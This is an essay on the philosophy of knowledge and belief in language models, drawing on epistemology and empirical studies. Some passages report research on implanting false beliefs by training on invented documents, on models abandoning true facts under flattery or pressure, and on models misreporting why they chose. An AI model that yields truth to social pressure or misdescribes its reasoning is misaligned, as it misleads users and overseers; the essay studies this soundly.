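# Do Neural Networks Know Things? Knowledge, Belief and Reasoning in Trained Networks and in People

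## What does it mean to say that a neural network knows something?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Most people use one through a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude. If someone asks "What is the capital of Australia?", the chatbot will reply "Canberra", and many users would casually say that the model knows the capital of Australia. Whether that is literally true is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Researchers also use the word "know" loosely. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point to a widely copied test from 2019 in which a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is".

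To say that a neural network knows something is to say more than that it answered correctly, because a correct answer can be luck. Someone who has never heard of Canberra and picks blindly from four Australian cities will be right a quarter of the time, and nobody would say that this person knew the answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes the philosopher Marshall Swain as saying that "lucky guesses do not constitute factual knowledge." There is some reason for the same caution with models. Fierro and colleagues note that a model may complete one sentence about the German capital with "Berlin" and a reworded version with "Hamburg". If a person did that, we would not say they knew the answer just because their first reply was right.

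Containing information is not enough for knowledge either. An atlas contains information but doesn't know anything. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) makes the same comparison with an encyclopedia. He accepts that a model "encodes" or "stores" knowledge, but he regards "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" as a figure of speech. Knowledge requires someone or something that takes the information to be true and is right by more than luck.

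### Knowing that something is the case

The question is about propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is the case. English also uses "know" for abilities, as when a bus driver knows how to get from Sydney to Canberra, and for what philosophers call acquaintance, as when a person who grew up in Canberra knows the city. Someone in Oslo can know that Canberra is the capital of Australia without knowing the route or having seen the city, so a network's lack of acquaintance with Canberra does not stop it from knowing this fact. Know-how is harder to set aside, because a sceptic may say that a model only knows how to continue sentences about Australia, while some philosophers hold that knowing a fact is itself a kind of ability.

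"Know" is also factive, meaning that nobody can know something false. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but they don't know it, however sure they are. A knower can therefore lose knowledge without changing. If Australia moved its capital tonight, a scientist wintering in Antarctica without a radio would no longer know that Canberra is the capital, and neither would a network that finished training last year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*, the philosopher Hazlett doubts that the English verb is factive but accepts that the state of knowledge requires truth.

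Truth is one of three conditions in the traditional analysis. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p. ("Traditional" is a little generous, since it was the critics of this analysis who first spelled it out, in the twentieth century.)

Belief is the state of taking something to be true. A person can believe something without thinking about it at the moment. Someone busy cooking, for example, still believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Philosophers disagree about what this state consists in.

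Justification is whatever makes a belief well founded. A good atlas or a competent teacher can supply it. A quiz contestant who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia because the name sounds stately has a true belief without justification.

To infer something is to accept it because something else one already accepts supports it. Suppose a woman believes that the federal parliament sits in the capital and that the capital is Canberra, and for that reason comes to believe that parliament sits in Canberra. She has inferred this, while her neighbour, who read in a brochure that parliament sits in Canberra, has the same belief without having inferred it.

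Reasoning is making one or more inferences to settle a question. The woman would be reasoning if she had started by wondering where to go to watch a parliamentary debate.

### From question to answer inside a language model

A neural network is a very large mathematical function that takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them in one layer after another, and outputs other numbers. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A large model has many billions of them, and they start out random. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. As this repeats over a vast amount of text, phrases like "Canberra, the capital of Australia" shape the weights without a programmer entering the fact. Developers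 usually then train the network on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. After that, the weights stay fixed while people use it.

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of blocks. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the two parts of each block. An attention layer carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A multi-layer perceptron then works on each position separately, combining the information already there and adding related material from the weights. After the last block, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again to produce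 the next one.

Their example of a stored fact is "Michael Jordan plays basketball". An attention layer brings "Michael" forward to the position of "Jordan". The perceptron layers combine the two names into a representation of the man and retrieve the associated feature that he plays basketball. Another attention layer carries this feature to the last position, where the network predicts the next word. The network presumably produces "Canberra" in a similar way, by combining "capital" and "Australia".

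One pass runs through a fixed number of blocks, which limits how much the network can work out before it has to produce a token. The network can loosen that limit by writing out its reasoning, much as people do long division on paper. To answer "What is the capital of the country whose largest city is Sydney?" in one word, it must get from Sydney to Australia and from Australia to Canberra before producing that word. If it first writes "Sydney is the largest city in Australia", the intermediate result is in the text, and every later pass can use it.

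When Shanahan was writing, users got models to write out reasoning steps by putting worked examples in the prompt or adding the words "think step by step". He thought the models were imitating arguments in the prompt and the training text, and that the resulting arguments were often valid but not guaranteed to be. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which makes models more likely to write steps that lead to correct answers, so imitation no longer fully explains where the steps come from. Even then, Shanahan thought it was harder to deny that models reason than to deny that they believe things, because the validity of an argument doesn't depend on its subject.

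### Shanahan's case against taking "knows" literally

Shanahan is firmer about knowledge. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is to the south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She gets the same answer from BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Alice might say that both of them knew. Shanahan accepts this as casual talk, an example of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which we treat a thing as if it were a rational agent because doing so is useful. But he thinks the word means something different in each case. Bob understands that a person is asking, and he can check his answer, for example by opening a book or debating it with a friend. The model inside BOT continues text. To get an answer from it, the developers of such a system put a hidden script before Alice's question that introduces a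 clever and knowledgeable AI agent, and the model supplies the next line.

Shanahan distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is a likely continuation of "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. In his nursery rhyme example, anyone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. The distinction is right, but a person can have both kinds of knowledge. A child who can complete the rhyme may also know where Burundi is. The example therefore leaves open whether a network also comes to know some facts as it learns which words follow which.

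Shanahan anticipates this reply. He argues that the bare model has no access to anything outside its text against which it could check what it produces, so nothing in its workings can be sensitive to truth as such. He holds that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world. It is fair to apply this requirement to people too. A man who learned about Canberra at school and never checked still meets it, because he would change his mind if the evening news reported a new capital. BOT does not meet it. A current assistant that searches the web and corrects itself when the results contradict its first answer is a less clear case. Shanahan finds talk of belief more compelling once a model is part of a larger system that consults outside sources, though he still urges caution, and his paper does not rule out that some system built on a language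 model could have beliefs.

Others doubt that saying a model "only predicts the next token" rules out much. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, observe that describing a person's behaviour in terms of neurons doesn't show that the person has no beliefs, and they ask why a lower-level description should rule out beliefs only in machines. They also complain that the next-token description is uninformative, because it fits a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital as well as one that answers "Canberra", so it cannot explain the difference. This seems to me a reason to look for better evidence than the training objective, rather than a proof that models know things.

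### Which thing would be the knower?

When Bob knows something, it is clear who knows it, but with a chatbot there are several candidates. Chalmers tries to choose among them in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*.

The weights are the obvious first candidate for the thing that knows, because they are what training changes. They are the same for every user and persist when nobody is using the model, but that need not rule them out, since a person in dreamless sleep still knows the capital of Australia. Beckmann and Butlin summarise other objections from Chalmers. A model in this sense is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere. It does not change during a conversation, whereas a participant would. It also behaves so differently across contexts that no single coherent set of beliefs fits it.

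The hardware is no better a candidate, because one conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. Chalmers chooses the conversation itself, or more exactly what he calls a thread, which is a series of processing steps that each receive the conversation so far from the step before. He compares such virtual things to an online shopping cart, an example that the essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats. A customer can fill and empty the cart even though it isn't located on any single machine.

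The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that this lasting conversation partner is an illusion, and compares it to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, each with the last one's notes. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than notes passes from one step to the next, because attention layers draw on the network's earlier internal results as well as on the words. In Llama 3 70B, an open model that they estimate is at most a twentieth the size of the leading ones, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. They disagree with Chalmers, however, about a service that switches models halfway through a chat. The new model has to reread the transcript and build its own internal states, so they would count two minds where he would count one thread. This hardly matters for the capital of Australia, since both models will have stored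 that fact. The conversation matters more for facts that the weights lack. If a user mentions that her sister has moved to Canberra, that information is available only in the rest of that conversation.

Another candidate is the character that the model presents, which researchers call a persona. The default persona is a helpful assistant, but a user can have the model play a quiz contestant who is convinced that Australia's capital is Sydney. A human actor playing that contestant would still believe that the capital is Canberra, but it is less clear that a network has an actor behind the role. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 result by Lampinen and colleagues, who found that the internal signal for whether a claim is true shifts with the persona. If that holds widely, what the network represents as true depends on the persona, and the question "what does the model believe?" may have no answer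 until someone specifies the persona.

The last candidate is the whole system, including its search engine and other tools. Suppose two systems both answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital. The first has the fact stored in its weights and has no web access. The second has a search engine, but its developers removed every mention of Australia's capital from the training text, so its weights never hold the fact. The fact is in the conversation from when the search result arrives until the user closes the window. Only the whole system could be said to have known the capital all along, because it could always look it up.

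A person with a phone is in much the same position as the search-equipped system. Ordinary usage is fairly clear that she doesn't know the capital of Australia until she looks it up, however quickly she could find it. After reading the answer she does know it, and she may still remember it next week. By that standard, the search-equipped system doesn't know the answer before it searches, and afterwards the conversation is the best candidate for what knows it. In the system without a search engine, the weights are at least a candidate. The two systems give identical replies, so the reply alone cannot show which of these, if any, knows the answer.

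### Quasi-beliefs and consciousness

On the traditional analysis, any of these candidates would need beliefs to know something, and many philosophers doubt that they have any. Chalmers sets this dispute aside by adapting interpretivism, the view that a system believes something if its behaviour is suitably interpretable as that of a believer. Most philosophers think belief requires more than this, and Chalmers uses the definition for a new term, *quasi-belief*, instead. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) reproduces the passage in which a system has a quasi-belief that p if it is behaviourally interpretable as believing that p. This leaves open whether the system also has a real belief. An assistant that answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, corrects a user who writes "Sydney", and plans a trip to parliament accordingly has the quasi-belief that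 Canberra is the capital, as does a person who does the same things.

Chalmers applies the term "quasi-belief" to the language models that people talk to, and he admits that very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs too. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has them about the shape of the apartment. Congdon objects that a term covering both a vacuum cleaner and a chatbot skips the interesting question, and that a state which one prompt can reverse is hardly a psychological state. The first objection is fair against anyone who offers quasi-belief as a substitute for belief, but Chalmers does not. The second has more force. An assistant that switches to "Sydney" because a user asked it to play a part is no great worry, but if it switched because the user sounded confident, even the quasi-belief would be doubtful. A true quasi-belief is not yet knowledge, because one would still have to show that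 it amounts to belief and that it is true by more than luck.

Whether a network has to be conscious to know something depends on the account of belief. Grzankowski and colleagues separate states such as knowledge, belief and desire, for which there are undemanding accounts, from conscious experience, which they think calls for much more caution. On one undemanding account, which doesn't mention experience, to believe that Canberra is the capital is to have an internal state that represents this and plays the right part in producing behaviour. On some other views, part of believing it is being disposed to have certain experiences, such as surprise at a headline that puts the federal parliament in Sydney. These views still allow that a sleeper knows the capital, since she would be surprised if she woke up and read the headline. A network that never felt anything would lack that part of the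 belief, so anyone who holds such a view has to decide whether the network is conscious before crediting it with knowledge.

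## Can a neural network have beliefs?

On the traditional analysis, knowledge requires belief, so if networks have no beliefs, they know nothing. Whether they have beliefs depends on how they behave and how they work, but also on what a belief is. Some philosophers hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, while others hold that it is to have a certain kind of representation in one's mind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes an estimate by Eric Schwitzgebel, a prominent defender of the dispositional view, that most philosophers of mind favour some version of the representational view.

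### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Dry salt is soluble, for example, because it would dissolve if put in water. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) argues that believing something is nothing more than having a suitable cluster of behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal dispositions. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia has behavioural dispositions to say "Canberra" in a quiz and to write it on a letter to the federal parliament. She has a cognitive disposition to conclude that it snowed in Canberra if she hears that it snowed in the capital. Her tendency to feel surprised by a headline that put parliament in Sydney is a phenomenal disposition, because it is a tendency to have a certain experience.

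On this account, drawing conclusions from a fact is part of believing it. But Schwitzgebel holds that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief, so someone can believe a fact and draw few conclusions from it. He compares beliefs to character traits. To be hot-tempered is to get angry easily and cool down slowly, and we can be sure that a man is hot-tempered without finding the temper in his brain.

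The tendencies hold only if nothing interferes. A woman who says "Sydney" because a man with a gun told her to still believes that the capital is Canberra. Failures without such interference do count against belief. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a child memorises for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but she is unsure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. She will get the date right, yet she won't conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no hidden fact about whether she really believes it. Saying that she does is reasonable when discussing her test score, but less reasonable when discussing her grasp of history. The same applies to a pupil who can write "Canberra" next to "Australia" in a list of capitals but has no idea what a capital is.

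### Belief* and the capital of Australia

Networks are hard to judge on the phenomenal dispositions because nobody knows whether they have experiences. Schwitzgebel thinks that a system without experiences would be an in-between believer at best, though *AI Wellbeing* reports that most theories posit no necessary link between belief and consciousness. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel introduces belief*, which is belief without any commitment to conscious experience, so that people can talk about machines without settling this question. Belief* resembles Chalmers's quasi-belief but has a more detailed list of conditions, which the table applies to the Canberra fact.

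| A language model believes* that P if: | Where P is "Canberra is the capital of Australia" |
|---|---|
| it consistently outputs P, or text to the same effect, when someone asks about P directly | it answers "Canberra" however the user words the question |
| it frequently outputs P when P is relevant to something else it is writing | it brings up Canberra in an essay on cities that were built to be capitals |
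| it rarely denies P, professes ignorance of P, or denies what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs* | it rarely writes "Sydney" or "I don't know", and rarely writes that the capital is on the coast |
| when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes Q easier to output later | when a user asks how far the capital is from Melbourne, it gives the distance from Canberra |
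| these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against P appears | it keeps to "Canberra" when a user merely insists on Sydney, but not when the user produces a new law that moves the capital |

Many people would also do imperfectly on the same tests. A man who answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital in a quiz may still assume, when he plans a holiday, that the parliament building is near the Sydney Opera House. Most of us would say that he believes Canberra is the capital but hasn't thought it through. Schwitzgebel therefore sets no exact pass mark for belief, and asks that the attribution be good enough for the purpose at hand.

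In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt, and finally said the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel concluded that the models of the time did not believe* most such things. He made an exception for widely shared facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, on which the models were very stable and made good use of inferential connections. Canberra being the capital of Australia is a slightly harder case, because many people think the capital is Sydney and some have written that it is. But the leading assistants of 2026 are much more reliable than the ones he tested, and they very probably meet the first four conditions for Canberra, though it is less certain that they meet the stability condition.

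### Belief as an internal representation

In *Against Dispositionalism* (2018), the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object to Schwitzgebel's approach. They think a scientific account of belief has to describe the machinery that produces the dispositions. On their theory, a belief is a relation to a structured representation in the mind, and psychologists find out what that relation is by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs. Two systems might then respond alike even though only one had beliefs. Schwitzgebel himself points out that a purely behavioural view would credit a solid lump of balsa wood with beliefs if, by some miracle, the lump always acted as a believer does.

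Schwitzgebel replies that a theory of belief built on the machinery of human minds would apply only to humans. If an alien said, did, felt and concluded everything that a believer does, most people would call it a believer, however strange its insides. He adds that we care what others believe because we care what they will do, feel and conclude. This is a good reply to anyone who insists on humanlike machinery, but it is less effective against someone who asks only that some inner state represent the fact and help produce the behaviour, since an alien or a network could meet that requirement without humanlike machinery.

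Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, work out a requirement of this kind for language models. They look for a mechanism by which a model internally tags a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag to decide what to output. An experimenter can learn whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering her a dollar if the one she picks happens. A model can't collect winnings, but researchers can inspect every number inside it, which gives them a practical reason to look there.

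Shanahan objects that a model only predicts text. One reply compares training to evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people track the truth about many things because doing so helped those ancestors reproduce. A network might likewise come to track the truth because that helps it predict text.

Researchers usually look for such a tag with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some piece of information off a network's internal activity. They run many true and false sentences through the network, record the activity each one causes, and train the probe to tell from that activity whether the sentence was true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions that a representation found this way must meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief.

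The first requirement is accuracy. On questions the model should get right, the probe's readings should mostly be true. A probe can easily meet this requirement for the wrong reasons. One early probe seemed accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but its makers had not included any sentences with "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added some, its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probe had picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

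Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with each other. If the network tags "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, it should tag "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as false, and rewording a statement should not change its tag. Uniformity requires the tag to take the same form across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence that the models of the time did not meet this second requirement. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found that the pattern of activity marking truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

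The last condition is use, which means the network has to rely on the tag when it produces its answers. Researchers can test this by altering the network's activity so that a true sentence carries the tag for falsehood, then checking whether the answers get worse as expected. Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that any model meets all four conditions, and they leave open whether belief also requires stability over time.

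These standards are hard to apply to people. No brain scan can identify the state that marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true for someone, and people credited one another with beliefs long before brain scans existed. Uniformity is a particularly odd requirement for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include it to make beliefs measurable, and a person whose brain handled geography and arithmetic quite differently would still have beliefs about both. Coherence and use are closer to what we expect of people.

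In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) distinguish a system's representations from what it does with them. They argue that language models satisfy the key conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of what it takes for an inner state to represent something. Their central example is a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could then use probes to determine from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they edited this activity to change a square, the model's moves changed to suit the new position, so it was evidently using an internal representation of the board.

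Having an internal board isn't enough for a model to have beliefs about the board. Goldstein and Levinstein say that nearly every theory also requires a believer to have robust dispositions to act, and they found the data on this inconclusive. Models changed their offers sensibly from round to round in bargaining games, which looks like planning. But small changes in the wording of a prompt could also change what a model did. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two possible answers. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or the model may have steady beliefs and a steady aim, such as pleasing the user, and what it says varies because it doesn't always say what it believes.

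### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationism is another name for interpretivism, the view that Chalmers adapted to define quasi-belief. Its defenders, among them Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a belief is real, not "quasi", if it explains and predicts behaviour well enough. On this view, beliefs and desires explain behaviour together. We explain why a woman boarded the train to Canberra by saying that she wants to watch a parliamentary debate and believes that parliament sits there. The usual objection is that the view is too permissive, since some versions might imply that a thermometer has beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* therefore distinguishes pure interpretationism from a supplemented kind, which adds background conditions that a believer must meet.

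Researchers can measure how well attributing beliefs to a model predicts its behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, forecasting the results of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. A model answered 16 different questions about each case. In Werewolf, some questions asked how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf, while others asked whether to vote that player out or take a bet at stated odds. The researchers inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers.

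With the most capable models, the inferred number ordered the remaining answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It worked much less well with weaker models, which also tended to treat a bet differently from an equivalent decision described in other terms. Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. An interpretationist can take this as strong evidence that these models have degrees of belief. Smolin and Wilder are more reserved, and say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still refuse to call the number a belief. They also tested only one-off decisions in which nobody argued with the model.

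### What happens when someone argues back

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They stated the claim persuasively in the prompt, edited a few of the network's weights directly, or trained the network further on 40,000 invented documents written as if the claim were true. A second model then spent four turns trying to persuade the first that the claim was false.

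When challenged, models that had the claim only from the prompt often gave it up, while the models trained on documents usually defended it. The trained models also applied the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven. The exceptions were mostly claims that clashed with basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but it could call the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel's account allows for a system like this to be somewhere between believing and not believing.

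Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models could be talked out of true and familiar claims, rather than implanted ones. They tried to persuade models of five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that 2 + 2 = 5 and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, with five fresh conversations for each model and claim. The user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything, turned the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised its style of arguing, but offered no evidence for the falsehood. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment.

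Every model gave in at least once. The October models typically gave in within three to eight turns. On the Barcelona question, some of them, including a Gemini model, gave in once the user got them to agree that they were friends and that friends trust each other. Several of the February models rejected such appeals but gave in later. They first conceded that their confidence was only a product of their training data, then applied that concession to the fact in question.

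The study counted a single surrender in five conversations as enough, so it shows that there was a way to break each model, but not how often it works. Sokol and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a conversation stopped at the first surrender, so the numbers of turns are rough. They expect that a person who ran out of replies would more often say "I can't answer your argument, but Madrid is still the capital". That prediction seems right for Madrid, but they didn't test it on people.

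A model's description of itself can differ from its behavior even without pressure. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four families of small models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that each scored low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. After each choice, the model named one attribute as the most important. From 400 problems per theme, they estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. In their statistical model, the log-odds of choosing option A equal a constant plus the weighted sum of the differences between the two options on the four attributes.

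This formula predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices on 100 new problems. But the model named the attribute that mattered most according to the formula in only 61.0 per cent of cases. Some of the mismatches, but not all, were near ties between two attributes. When the model and the formula disagreed, hiding the formula's top attribute changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, while hiding the one the model had named changed it in 36 per cent. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have belief-like priorities only in a weak sense, limited to the kind of decision at hand.

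People also misreport the reasons for their choices. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings, and shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as the reason. Their answers show that they were poor judges of why they had chosen as they did, but it would be strange to conclude that they had no beliefs about stockings.

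### No belief, weak belief or mixed belief

If a model abandons the answer "Madrid" because a user called the model a friend, it may never have believed that Madrid was the capital. Grzankowski and colleagues call this kind of argument the robustness strategy. It assumes that a system with some capacity would succeed wherever that capacity is enough for success, so a failure should make us less confident that the system has it. They accept such failures as evidence only if nothing else explains them equally well, because a competent system can perform badly for incidental reasons. For example, many people who know that the Ark was Noah's still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it, and nobody infers from this that they have no beliefs about Noah.

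A model that abandons its answer under pressure may only be going along with the user. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines in a room full of actors who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. People went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time. Many said afterwards that they had thought the group was wrong but hadn't wanted to stand out, while others had come to doubt their own judgment. A model could likewise write "Barcelona" without any change in what it believes* about Spain.

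To check whether a model has changed its belief or is only being polite, one can ask it for something that depends on the fact. Suppose that after agreeing that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, the model helps the same user plan a visit to the Spanish parliament. If it books a hotel in Madrid, it was only being polite. If it books one in Barcelona, the change has spread to its other dispositions, at least in that conversation. One of the models that accepted a flat Earth went on to describe how horizons and sunsets would work on it, but as Sokol and colleagues point out, it could have done that while merely supposing that the Earth was flat. Whichever hotel the model books, its weights have not changed, and in a new conversation it will again treat Madrid as the capital. The belief has therefore survived if it belongs to the weights, but may have been lost if it belongs to the conversation.

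When a model's answer really changes from user to user, calling its belief weak can be misleading. A quiz contestant who would bet at 60 to 40 that Canberra is Australia's capital has a weak belief, and she would show the same moderate confidence whoever asked her. Schwitzgebel describes a different case, in which Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. When a friend raises the subject, she denies it with complete sincerity, but when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is sure of it. An average confidence of 0.6 would not describe her at either moment. A model that firmly tells one user "Canberra" and, after some flattery, just as firmly tells another "Sydney" is more like Geraldine than like the contestant. It has some of a believer's dispositions and lacks others, and it is useful to report which.

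None of this rules out beliefs in networks. Grzankowski and colleagues think it reasonable to take talk about models' beliefs at face value until there is a good reason not to. In the capital of Australia example, this default holds up well on the dispositional and interpretationist views if one ignores phenomenal dispositions. On the representational view, it depends on whether researchers find an inner state that marks the fact as true and guides what the model does across conversations.

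### Can there be knowledge without belief?

All this matters for knowledge only if knowledge requires belief, which some philosophers deny. In *Knowledge—By Examples* (1966), Colin Radford described a French Canadian, Jean, who insists that he knows no English history. A friend quizzes him anyway. Jean thinks he is guessing, but he gets several answers right, including the year Elizabeth I died, 1603. He had once learned these dates but no longer remembered learning them. Radford concluded that Jean knew the date, because he had learned it and not forgotten it, but did not believe it. David Armstrong and others have replied that Jean did believe it without realising it.

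Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2013) put a similar story to ordinary readers in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*. Kate has revised the date of Elizabeth's death many times for an exam. With a minute left she panics, decides she has to guess, and writes "1603". Most readers said that Kate knew the date, but only a minority said that she believed it. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer answered that readers had taken "believe" to mean what was going through Kate's mind at that moment. When Rose and Schaffer made clear that they were asking about the standing state, which a person keeps while asleep, most readers said she believed it too.

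A network might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3, and write, "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not sure." On Radford's view, the network can know the answer despite its hesitation, if the answer is right because the network learned the fact and retained it, as Jean did. But if the software picks each word at random according to these probabilities, the same network will answer "Sydney" about three times in ten. This complicates the comparison with Jean, who gave an answer he had retained. If he would have said 1558 on three days out of ten, it would be less clear that he knew.

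The experiment with Kate suggests that many people would say the hesitant network knows the capital, but would be less willing to say it believes what it knows. If Rose and Schaffer are right, this is little evidence that knowledge is possible without belief. To know the capital, the network would still need the standing dispositions, such as giving the right distance from Melbourne, and its expressed doubt would be just one disposition that doesn't fit the belief.

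Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), holds that knowledge is a basic state of mind that cannot be analysed into belief plus further ingredients, and that believing something is, roughly, treating it as if one knew it. This is compatible with the claim that whoever knows something also believes it. But on his view, showing that a network has justified true beliefs would not be enough to show that it knows things. He also argues that people can know something without being in a position to know that they know it. If a network has states of mind at all, it might therefore say "I'm not sure" about something it knows because it is unaware that it knows it.

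In *Knowledge Before Belief*, the psychologist Jonathan Phillips and colleagues (2021) argue that recognizing what others know is a more basic ability than recognizing what they believe. Apes and monkeys track whether a rival has seen where the food is, but there is much less evidence that they understand a rival's false belief. Young children talk about what people know before they talk about what people think, and adults judge whether someone knows a fact faster than whether they believe it. If this is right, it is natural for users to say that a chatbot, even a hesitant one, knows the capital of Australia without first deciding that it believes anything. But this is evidence about how people attribute knowledge, and they could attribute it just as quickly to a system that knows nothing.

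## Does a network have justification for what it gets right?

Suppose a network believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The belief is true, but the traditional analysis equates knowledge with justified true belief, so the network also needs a justification. Roderick Chisholm worded this condition as having adequate evidence, and A. J. Ayer as having "the right to be sure". A woman who has just read "Canberra" in a good atlas meets the condition on either wording. It is less obvious what the network has that could justify its belief.

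### Smith's ten coins

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that if she is justified in believing one thing and deduces another from it, she is justified in believing the second too.

In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has strong evidence for it. Yet he doesn't know it, because it is true on account of the coins in his own pocket,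 which he never counted.

In one case of this kind, a teacher who wrongly thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia tries to trick a pupil by telling her that it is Canberra. She has good reason to trust him, and her new belief is true, but only because he was wrong about the capital.

Most philosophers concluded that knowledge requires a further condition besides justified true belief, or that something else should replace justification. Many still think that a knower needs some sort of justification.

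### Born in Sweden

A network can also be right for the wrong reason. Given the words "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model may correctly continue with "Sweden". Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that the model may have stored her birthplace or may only be guessing from a Swedish-sounding name. Lindgren was her husband's surname, so a model that relied on it would have given the same answer if she had been born in another country.

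Someone who meets a Lindgren at a party has some evidence that she comes from Sweden. If a surname is enough evidence to justify the belief, the model's answer is strictly a Gettier case, a justified belief that is true partly by luck. Otherwise it is a guess with good odds. Either way, the model doesn't know where Lindgren was born.

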